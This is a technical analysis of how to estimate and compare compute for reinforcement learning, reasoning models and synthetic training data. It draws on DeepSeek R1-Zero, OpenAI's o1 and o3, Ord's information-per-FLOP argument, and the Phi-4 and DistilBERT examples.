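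DeepSeek has published unusually full details about R1-Zero, an experimental model it released alongside DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The company trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the DeepSeek-V3 base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples.

### One training step and its cost

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, one training step for R1-Zero has four parts:

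1. The trainer draws 32 questions from a fixed set, such as competition mathematics problems.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, or 512 in total.
3. A program checks each attempt by comparing the final answer with a stored one or by running the code against tests. A correct mathematics answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and a smaller program checks the format.
4. The algorithm updates the parameters to make the better attempts in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely.

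The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them, even though generating the attempts took just as much compute.

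Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive the compute for such a step from the same assumptions as the 6ND rule. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2N operations, and learning from it takes the usual 6N, where N is the number of active parameters. GRPO often also runs a reference model, an earlier copy of the model that the algorithm uses to limit how far the new one drifts. That takes another forward pass, so the total is

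C ≈ (2N + 2N + 6N) × T = 10 × N × T,

where T is the number of rollout tokens, including the prompts. Without a reference model, the factor is 8 instead of 10. A rollout token therefore takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as much compute as a token of pre-training text.

Other set-ups take more compute. For the last part of R1's training, DeepSeek scored helpfulness with a reward model that had the same architecture as R1, which adds at most 2N per token. An older algorithm, PPO, also trains a value model to predict the reward. The value model is usually about as large as the main model, so training it adds at least 6N per token.

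The factor also changes if the developer discards rollouts or reuses them. Ignoring the reference model, the compute per token kept for training is

2N / (share of tokens kept) + 6N × (number of times each is used).

If a developer keeps a quarter of the generated tokens and trains on them once, each kept token takes 8N FLOPs to generate and 6N to train on, or 14N in total. If it keeps every token and trains on each four times, each distinct token takes 2N + 24N = 26N FLOPs, or 6.5N per pass. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives failed attempts zero weight, so on a problem that the model solves one time in ten, nine in ten attempts use compute for generation but don't contribute to the update. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time, split them into 16 batches and used each batch once.

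All these factors leave out attention, which matters more for reasoning models because their answers are so long. In DeepSeek-V3, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters do once a token has about 5,000 tokens before it, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Later designs reduce the arithmetic for attention. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% of the operations per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs. An estimate based only on parameters would put V4-Pro higher, because it activates more parameters per token.

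### R1-Zero: from a fifth to less than a hundredth

Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Epoch AI read two inputs, 8,000 steps and about 4,000 tokens per attempt, from the R1 paper's charts. DeepSeek hadn't yet published the other two, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions per step and 64 attempts per question, as in an earlier DeepSeek project, and called these numbers the largest source of uncertainty. Despite this uncertainty, Epoch AI used the one-fifth estimate in its 2025 article with Google DeepMind staff to show how much a little reinforcement learning could achieve, citing a rise from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Erben and colleagues give a similar post-training share for R1, about 20%.

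A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the missing numbers. R1-Zero generated 512 attempts per step rather than 65,536. Over 10,400 steps, that made 5.3 million attempts, about a hundredth of the total Epoch AI had assumed. The paper reports that the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The average length of an attempt is still uncertain. Attempts grew longer during training, especially after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The table applies the 10N formula to three assumed average lengths.

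| Average length of an attempt | Tokens generated | Compute (FLOP) | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 21 billion | 7.9 × 10^21 | 0.24% |
| 10,000 tokens | 53 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Every attempt at the limit | 211 billion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 2.4% |

Attention would raise all three figures, but the true share is very unlikely to be close to a fifth. The hardware confirms this. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. Even at 100% utilisation of the 8-bit peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for this chip, the chips could have performed only 5.5 × 10^23 operations in that time, which is less than the estimate of 6.1 × 10^23.

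The correction hardly matters for a chart of total training compute, because it lowers R1-Zero's total by less than a fifth. It matters much more for a chart of reinforcement-learning compute, where the first well-known point was probably 30 to 80 times too high.

### Why chip-hours give a different share

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 H800-hours, or 3.8% of the 2,664,000 used for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives almost the same figure, 3.75%, and calls it a share of pre-training compute. Measured in operations, the share was probably between 0.24% and 0.6%, or 6 to 16 times smaller.

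The gap comes from utilisation. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek-V3's pre-training ran at about 23% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed. On the same basis, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran at only 1.4% to 3.6%, or somewhat more if attention is included. Epoch AI had considered about 5% utilisation unrealistically low.

Generating text one token at a time helps explain such low figures. In pre-training, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel each time it reads the parameters from memory. When the model writes an attempt, each token depends on the one before, so each read produces only one more token for each attempt in progress. Attempts also finish at different times, and a few long ones could hold up much of a round. R1-Zero's 198 hours covered 650 rounds of generation and training, or about 18 minutes per round. At 50 tokens per second, roughly the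 speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to users, a single attempt of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. DeepSeek shortened the wait with a component that guesses several tokens ahead, and ran slow checks, such as testing code, while other work continued.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis by Denain and Wu (2026), assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, but its appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero achieved roughly 2% to 5% of the 16-bit peak speed that the analysis uses for most models, which fits the appendix's range better.

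The choice between these ranges affects any estimate that starts from chip-hours. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model built from Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* converts this to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation, but notes that this rate may not apply to reinforcement learning. At 5% utilisation, the estimate would be 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Both estimates are below 1% of the model's pre-training compute.

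The amount of compute in a GPU-hour also depends on the chip. The largest run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* took 100,000 GPU-hours, nearly the same as R1-Zero, but it used Nvidia's GB200, which has more than twice the peak speed of the H800 used for R1-Zero.

Chip-hours and FLOP will diverge further in absolute terms as reinforcement learning grows. Suppose reinforcement learning takes as many chip-hours as pre-training but runs at 10% utilisation, compared with 25% for pre-training. Including it then doubles total chip-hours but raises total FLOP by 40%. Those increases equal about five months and two and a half months of the industry's growth, which is fivefold a year. Chip-hours are the better measure of what a developer had to pay for, while FLOP is the better measure of how much arithmetic went into the model.

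### The share in later models

The share also depends on which models count as part of the run. Training R1 itself took 41,000 chip-hours and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000, which together equal 1.7% of V3's pre-training. But R1-Zero wrote the first worked examples for R1, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 then cleaned up. Including R1-Zero brings the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5%. These figures exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model, which used older A100 chips.

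The finished V3 chat model, in turn, learned its reasoning partly from a model in the R1 series, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists only 5,000 chip-hours for the chat model's post-training. That R1-series model had started from the V3 base, so anyone adding up the compute of every ancestor has to avoid counting the base model's pre-training twice.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning budget had passed 10% of pre-training cost by December 2025, and credits the model's performance to this increase. Assuming utilisation of 10% for reinforcement learning and 25% for pre-training, a 10% budget means reinforcement learning used about 4% as many operations as pre-training if "cost" means chip-hours or money. If "cost" means operations, it used about 25% as many chip-hours. At the extremes of Denain and Wu's main utilisation ranges, the 4% figure could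 range from 1.4% to 13%.

The early estimate for R1 implies that the share halved in 2025, from 20% to a little over 10%. DeepSeek's own chip-hours imply that it rose, from 3.8% for R1-Zero, or 5.5% for the whole R1 project, to more than 10%. The second conclusion is much better supported, although the two papers may not define cost in the same way.

Some developers report time instead. For Olmo 3 32B, *Olmo 3* reports about 47 days for pre-training and 9 days for post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples and on preferences as well as reinforcement learning. Post-training therefore took 19% as long as pre-training, but days are comparable only if the number of chips stays the same. Pre-training ran on 512 GPUs for 9.5 days and on 1,024 for most of the rest, for a total of about a million GPU-hours. Nine days of post-training would be 11% of that total on 512 GPUs, or 5.5% on 256.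 The nine days also include repeated runs to find good settings, and time for evaluation and merging. This work is part of making the model, but most compute estimates leave it out.

Developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs, according to Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, part of a textbook on post-training. Its example is Tülu 3, an open recipe whose developers ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models with about 7 billion parameters. If that ratio applied to a model whose final reinforcement learning took 1% of pre-training compute, developing the recipe would have taken 10% to 100% of pre-training compute.

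DeepSeek-V4 raises a related problem, because DeepSeek trained specialist models for different domains and then distilled them into one. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the attempts and a teacher scores every token (*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The student's generation and training take 8N per token, and each teacher that processes the text adds 2N, where N is now the teacher's active parameter count. This final stage may be small compared with the training of the specialists. If five specialists each took 3% of pre-training compute and the distillation took 2%, counting the specialists would raise the share from 2% to 17%. For V4-Pro, a share of just over 3% would bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in EU law.

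Reinforcement learning's share of compute can also be very low because a model has already learned from another developer's reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took under 0.01% of pre-training compute, with 90 steps of 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. Microsoft had already fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, just as Nvidia had used R1's reasoning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. The estimate for Phi-4-reasoning also uses 6N per token, so it would be a third higher at 8N.

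There is some experimental evidence that reinforcement learning's share of compute should rise as budgets grow. Shen and colleagues trained small language models on chess games and then on chess puzzles to find the best split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget increased. Chess has exact rewards and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, so these percentages probably don't apply to general models.

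### What to count as data

R1-Zero's experience can be counted in at least five units.

| Unit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Distinct reasoning prompts | about 88,000 |
| Prompts drawn, including repeats | 333,000 |
| Rollouts, each with its own reward | 5.3 million |
| Rollout tokens | roughly 21 to 53 billion |
| Parameter updates | 10,400 |

Even the number of prompts is uncertain. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 88,000 reasoning problems: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 8,000 in bug fixing, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. But it also reports that training covered the data 1.6 times, which would imply 208,000 distinct prompts. The list may describe a different version of the dataset from the one used for R1-Zero.

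Tokens are the right unit for estimating compute but a poor measure of experience. DeepSeek could have doubled the tokens, rollouts and rewards by sampling 32 attempts per question instead of 16, without adding any new problems. The token count also rose because the model learned to write longer answers. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning adds less than half a percent to DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, so it would be almost invisible on a chart of training tokens.

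The number of distinct prompts shows how many problems a developer had to find or write. The prompts contain very little text. The mathematics problems average 122 tokens, so all 26,000 total about 3 million tokens. A problem's value depends on how difficult it is for the model being trained, because a problem that the model always solves or never solves provides no signal under GRPO. A prompt count therefore has to be interpreted relative to a particular model, since some of the same problems would be useless for training a stronger one.

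The number of rewards measures how often the model received feedback. The number of rollouts is not a substitute, because the amount of feedback per rollout depends on the training method. R1-Zero received only a check of its answer and format for each rollout, whereas in on-policy distillation a teacher scores every token.

Models that learn to use tools also need environments (the software, files and tests they work with). One environment can support many prompts. Shen and colleagues had 156,000 chess puzzles for post-training but needed only one program to check moves. Each of DeepSeek's bug-fixing problems came with its own code and tests. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had models generate whole environments for its Kimi K2 model, including tools, tasks and marking criteria. This method can quickly increase the number of environments without adding much variety. *DeepSeek-V4*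 describes a system that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated copies of a computer system) at the same time. That figure measures capacity rather than the number of distinct environments, because many sandboxes may hold copies of the same one. Training-compute figures also leave out much of the work inside the sandboxes, because it runs on ordinary processors.

The choice of unit matters even more when one stage mixes text and rollouts. Song and colleagues train on both together, and their system can set the mixture by tokens or by examples. If rollouts average 5,000 tokens and text documents average 1,000, a mixture with equal numbers of each is 83% rollouts by tokens.

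Developers currently report such different quantities that no single column can hold them.

| Model | Published figure for reinforcement learning or post-training | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours; 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts | 3.8% of chip-hours; about 0.24% to 0.6% of FLOP |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 147,000 H800-hours | 5.5% of chip-hours |
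| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | under 1% of FLOP |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90 steps of 512 rollouts | under 0.01% of FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A ratio to pre-training | over 10% of "cost" |
| Olmo 3 32B | About 9 days for all post-training | 19% of days |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Hundreds of thousands of simultaneous sandboxes | cannot be calculated from this figure |

Four numbers would make most of these entries comparable: active parameters, tokens generated, tokens used for training (counting repeats) and chip-hours. The first three give the compute, which together with the chip-hours gives the utilisation. The number of distinct prompts and environments belongs in a separate data series from text tokens.

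## OpenAI's o1 and o3: is reinforcement-learning compute worth the same as pre-training compute?

Predicting what a model can do from the sum of its pre-training and reinforcement-learning compute assumes that an operation improves the model by about the same amount in either stage. Two ways of checking this assumption seem to give opposite results. A model seems to receive thousands or even millions of times less information per operation from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. Yet judging by benchmark scores, the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1 seems to have improved the model many times more per operation than pre-training did.

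OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and released its successor, o3, in April 2025. Both write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train them to do so. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

### Bits per operation

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord bases his argument on how much information a model can learn from its training. Picking the correct next token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can't learn more than that from a token of pre-training text. Much of any text is predictable, so Ord estimates that a token supplies only about 3 bits for most of pre-training.

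In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, a rollout supplies at most one bit, however long it is. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for o1's generation, which gives 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens, which gives a millionth of a bit per token. A rollout token takes about a third more compute than a token of pre-training text. Per FLOP, pre-training therefore supplies about 40,000 times as much information as reinforcement learning with the shorter rollouts, and 4 million times as much as with the longer ones.

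Rollout length is only half of the calculation:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Longer rollouts reduce the number of samples per FLOP. The number of bits per sample depends on the pass rate p, the share of attempts that succeed:

bits per sample = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, this gives exactly 1 bit. At 0.1%, it gives

0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.00144 = 0.011 bits,

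because the model almost always fails and learns little from failing again. A pass rate of 99.9% gives the same figure. With 16 attempts per question, as in R1-Zero's training, a model with a 0.1% pass rate would fail every attempt on 98% of questions and learn nothing from them. Developers therefore try to choose problems of middling difficulty. Self-play does this automatically, since a program that plays against its equal wins about half its games.

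Pre-training largely determines the pass rate at which reinforcement learning starts, so even on this measure, a unit of reinforcement-learning compute isn't worth a fixed amount of pre-training compute.

### Why a few bits can be worth a lot

Ord points out that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty online comment is almost useless, while knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always useful.

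*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how little a model has to change to benefit from reinforcement learning. The researchers froze a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. They argue that a worked solution contains many irrelevant details, such as its phrasing, which the model can't separate from the useful part. A reward contains much less information, but all of it is about whether the model succeeded.

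The run used 7,500 problems, 4 attempts per problem and 3 epochs, so it supplied at most 90,000 bits. At 3 bits per token, that is as much information as 30,000 tokens of web text, which would hardly improve a model's mathematics. The 15-point gain may overstate the improvement in reasoning, because Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88% for the model before the run, under a different set-up. On an average of six tests, most of them harder, training 13 parameters raised the score from 40% to 50%, and training all of them raised it to 55%. So few bits could raise the scores this much because pre-training had already given the model most of the ability it needed.

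More information per token helps, but by much less than the bit counts suggest. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team for a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 55% to 68% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation, with a teacher scoring every token, reached 74% in 1,800 GPU-hours. The feedback was probably thousands of times denser, but it reduced GPU-hours only about tenfold, and the reduction would be smaller if the count included the teacher's own training. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text also gives feedback on every token, but Thinking Machines estimates that it needs 9 to 30 times as much compute as on-policy distillation for the same score, partly because it doesn't train the student to recover from its own mistakes.

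The limit of one bit per rollout also applies only to pass-or-fail rewards. AlphaGo Zero trained on a detailed target from its search for every position, as well as the winner of every game. Partial credit can raise the limit for language models too, although Ord doubts a model could get more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

### What o1's scores imply

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI guessed that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and judged that the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference. It isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

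Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much pre-training compute a GPT model would need to match o1. It fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to OpenAI's GPT models and finds where the curve reaches o1's score. Matching o1 on GPQA Diamond would take about 9 times GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

We can use this to find the weight w that would make a weighted sum give the right answer. If reasoning training took a share r of pre-training compute, then

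1 + w × r = 9.

If r is 10%, w is 80, so one operation of reasoning training did as much as 80 operations of pre-training. If r is 1%, w is 800. The weight w therefore depends heavily on r, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

The weight given to reinforcement-learning compute also depends on the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model from Anthropic, the equivalent gain in compute was four times higher on a mock version of AIME than on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, which implies a weight near zero. Reasoning barely improved results on a creative writing test and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. The weight may be lower for most real work than for most benchmarks, because benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers, and these suit reinforcement learning best.

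### Separating training from longer answers

Part of o1's gain came from using more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI estimated from Claude models that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If o1's factor of 9 is likewise a factor of 3 from training multiplied by a factor of 3 from longer thinking, and r is again 10%, the weight for the training alone falls from 80 to 20.

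Ord thinks the training's contribution was smaller still. Even with its thinking mode off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes answers two to three times as long as its predecessor's, so a direct comparison of the two models attributes some of the effect of length to training. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord plots scores against the number of tokens written. The gap between the older model and the newer model's trend line at the same length is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing longer answers.

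| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The split assumes that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the base for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also attributes to longer answers gains that the older model could not have achieved by writing more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1 probably does more than just elaborate step-by-step prompting* describes a test in which Epoch AI let GPT-4o write up to a million tokens per question, by revising its answer or taking a majority vote among many. GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose only slightly and stayed far below that of o1-preview, an early version of o1. GPT-4o needed reinforcement learning before long answers could help much, and most of the benefit of that training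 appears only when the model writes long answers. Any division of the gain between training and longer answers is therefore partly arbitrary, and the value of reinforcement-learning compute depends on how much compute users devote to each answer.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that some increases in length reflect larger tasks rather than a way to improve performance. A larger task takes a model more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours, so the better measure is the model's cost relative to a person's. This distinction matters little for the table, where both models answer the same questions, but it matters more for long software projects.

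### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

o1's scores show what the first round of reinforcement learning achieved. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates what more would achieve, using the slopes of two charts from o1's launch. One plots o1's AIME score against training compute and the other against the compute used per answer, each on a logarithmic compute axis spanning a factor of about 100. Across that range, more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while more compute per answer raised it from roughly 20% to 80%. Since the slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the effect of 100 times more compute per answer.

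The figure is sensitive to small differences in reading the chart. A rise from 33% to 66% over two tenfold increases is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so a rise of 60 points would take a factor of about 4,300. Ord reads a later chart as showing a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which gives a factor of about 7,400. Ord also notes that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. That fits the rule, but o3 may also have had a different base model or better training methods.

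To compare reinforcement learning with pre-training, Ord uses two earlier estimates that 100 times more pre-training is worth about 1,000 times more compute per answer. By the first rule, that increase in compute per answer is worth a million times more reinforcement learning. Since a million is 100 cubed, matching the gain from multiplying pre-training compute by some factor would require multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by the cube of that factor.

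This rule concerns growth factors, so it doesn't mean that each operation of reinforcement learning is worth little. The table shows what the rule would imply for a model whose reinforcement-learning compute starts at 1% of its pre-training compute.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Pre-training compute with the same effect | Value of each added operation, in pre-training operations |
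|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | From 1× to 2.2× | 13 |
| From 10% to 100% | From 2.2× to 4.6× | 2.8 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | From 4.6× to 10× | 0.6 |

OpenAI could scale up reinforcement learning for o1 with little additional compute because it had done so little of it before. Scaling up further takes much more compute once reinforcement learning uses as much as pre-training. Ord believes that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025, judging by a chart from the model's launch. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from there would multiply total training compute by 5.5.

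The low information content of rewards can't fully explain the shallow slope. If every gain took 40,000 times as much compute in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, the curve would move to the right on a logarithmic chart but keep its slope. For the slope to be shallower, the information per FLOP has to fall during training. Longer rollouts could have this effect. R1-Zero's answers lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so its total compute grew roughly with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute would then allow only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope if gains depend on the number of steps. The cube in Ord's rule would become a square, and matching 100 times more pre-training compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute instead of a million times more.

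Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's analysis but advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure. The charts have few data points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from their compute axes. Ord found a later version with relative numbers, which confirms the factor of 100 but not the absolute amounts. Better methods can also change the slope. In one comparison, the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used. Doubling o1's slope would cut Ord's factor from 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement-learning compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost.

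Epoch AI also doubts that long answers will stay expensive. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, so the total cost fell to roughly a third.

### Base models, ceilings and tests

Larger experiments confirm that returns vary with the training method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the study that introduced ScaleRL, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and fitted this curve:

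score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so no amount of compute would bring the less precise version to a score of 0.55. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so an exchange rate measured in a small experiment could favor the wrong method in a large one.

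The base model matters as well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, notes that a larger mixture-of-experts model in the ScaleRL study matched an 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, the score after training followed

score = f(pre-training loss) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref),

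where N is the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens, C the reinforcement-learning compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The slope g rises with T, so more pre-training makes each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning more valuable. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it gives an operation of reinforcement learning the same value whatever model it is applied to. A check on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a language model with a billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

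The answer can also depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, but more pre-training was often the better use of compute for raising the share solved within 16 attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found a similar split when they trained language models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Success at the first attempt usually rose, but success within 1,024 attempts often fell, especially in mathematics. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, a Qwen model's success rose from 4% to 10% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. On many tasks outside mathematics, the results of Qwen and Gemma models trained on the same problems moved in opposite directions.

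The choice of performance metric matters too. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games. Average game scores didn't extrapolate well to larger runs, but Elo ratings, calculated by comparing agents' results on the same game levels, rose steadily with compute. In Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points. The best model size for Craftax didn't grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws needn't exist for every environment.

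### Can a fixed weight be justified?

No fixed weight for reinforcement-learning compute is defensible if the total is meant to measure ability. Suppose a model has three times the pre-training compute of its predecessor, plus reinforcement-learning compute equal to twice the predecessor's total. Growth is fivefold in an unweighted sum, 29-fold with a weight of 13 (from the first row of the table above), and 4.2-fold with a weight of 0.6. A forecaster could get almost any trend by choosing a weight that was reasonable for some model on some test.

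A weight of 1 is defensible for counting arithmetic, since the count isn't meant to measure what the arithmetic achieves. It also has an economic justification, because developers should move operations between pre-training and reinforcement learning whenever that would improve the model. At the best split, the last operation in each stage therefore adds the same amount. Under Ord's cube rule, that split gives reinforcement learning a quarter of the total. This falls within the 20% to 28% that Shen and colleagues extrapolate for their chess models, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

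The economic argument holds only for the last operation spent on each kind of training, and only on the tasks the developer cares about. It assumes a budget in FLOP. If the budget is in chip-hours, and reinforcement learning runs at 10% utilisation and pre-training at 25%, the last operation of reinforcement learning has to be worth 2.5 times as much as the last operation of pre-training. The argument also assumes that the developer found the best split, and early reasoning models such as o1 probably used far less reinforcement learning than that.

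An unweighted total of pre-training and reinforcement-learning compute thus understates the progress of the first reasoning models, and if returns diminish as Ord expects, it will overstate the progress of models trained mainly by reinforcement learning. To predict ability, forecasters should keep the two kinds of compute separate and estimate their joint effect for each group of tasks. They should also record how much compute each model used per answer, because changing that amount alone could move o1's score on a single benchmark by 60 points.

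## Phi-4 and SYNTH: compute spent on generating the training data

A total of pre-training and reinforcement-learning compute leaves out the compute other models used to generate part of the training text. Generating that text can take more compute than the training itself, and conventions differ on how much of this compute to count in the new model's total.

### How one model's text trains another

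Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters that Microsoft released in December 2024, learned mostly from model-written text. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe about 50 types of synthetic dataset, each with its own procedure. A typical one has four steps:

1. The developers select "seed" passages from web pages, books and code, and score them for factual and reasoning content.
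2. A language model turns each seed into exercises, discussions or worked problems.
3. A model criticises the drafts and improves them.
4. Automatic checks discard bad results, for example by running code against tests.

A model wrote several independent answers to each question collected from websites. The developers dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, they took the most common answer as correct.

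In distillation on output probabilities, by contrast, the teacher usually processes existing text instead of generating new text. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the student is trained to match 100,000 probabilities at each position instead of one correct token. Processing existing text takes the teacher about as much arithmetic per token as generating text, but fewer chip-hours. Generated text is easier to store and filter than the probabilities, and a student with any tokeniser can learn from it.

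DistilBERT, the historical example of distillation, is a 2019 model that learned from Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute. If the 3% covers only DistilBERT's own computation, adding BERT's forward passes would raise it to nearly 5%. Those passes take 2 operations per BERT parameter for each token, while training DistilBERT takes 3.6, because training uses 6 operations per parameter and DistilBERT has 0.6 times as many parameters. Adding BERT's own training brings the total to about 105%. That is 35 times the 3% figure, a difference equal to more than two years of growth at fivefold a year.

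### Training, running and filtering

Producing model-written training data takes compute to train the teacher model, run it, and filter its output. Training the teacher takes 6ND FLOP, regardless of how much text it later generates. Running it takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each prompt token and each generated token. Filtering adds the compute used by any model that evaluates the drafts, and it also increases the compute spent running the teacher, because rejected drafts have to be generated too.

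Suppose a teacher with N parameters writes ten drafts, and a judge of the same size picks the best. Each token kept then takes 10 × (2N + 2N) = 40N FLOP, nearly seven times the compute needed to train a model of that size on the token once. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer could also generate 100 drafts and keep one, so the compute can't be determined from the finished corpus. Calculating it requires the developer's records of everything generated.

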